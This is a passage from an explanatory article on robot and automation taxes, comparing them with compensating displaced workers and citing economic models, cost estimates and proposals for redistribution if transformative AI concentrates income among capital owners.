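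Supporters would also rather compensate people who lose from automation than slow it down. Most of the economists who built the tax models agree in principle. In Costinot and Werning's model, the best robot tax is zero if the government can pay each person whatever it likes. They also found that technological progress is always welcome, even when tax tools are limited. Lehr and Restrepo would prefer to target help at workers disrupted by automation, but they think it may be costly to tell those workers apart from people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons.

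Cost is another obstacle to compensating workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government would have to pay the average worker whose job is automated about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in all, to match the benefit of their tax on automation. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the programme for workers displaced by trade. Beraja and Zorzi put the present value of spending that much every year at $27.6 billion, about a fortieth of the cost of compensation.

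Both policies also depend on future politicians keeping their promises. A government can promise compensation and never pay it, while a worker whose job lasts five more years has received the wages. A temporary tax may remain after it has served its purpose. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, a government that has promised to end its robot tax always has a reason to keep the tax, because there are still routine workers to help.

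If AI eventually does all essential work, slowing it down will not be enough to prevent lasting inequality. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that nearly all income would then go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They expect only two kinds of policy to reduce inequality permanently: giving everyone a share of that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone an income.

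A robot tax would pay for very little of this. If each of the 38,500 industrial robots that American factories installed in 2025 cost $100,000, a 7.5% tax would have raised about $290 million, or roughly a dollar per adult. The money would have to come from much broader taxes on capital or consumption. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that even taxing what people consume may become inadequate if autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of the economy's resources.
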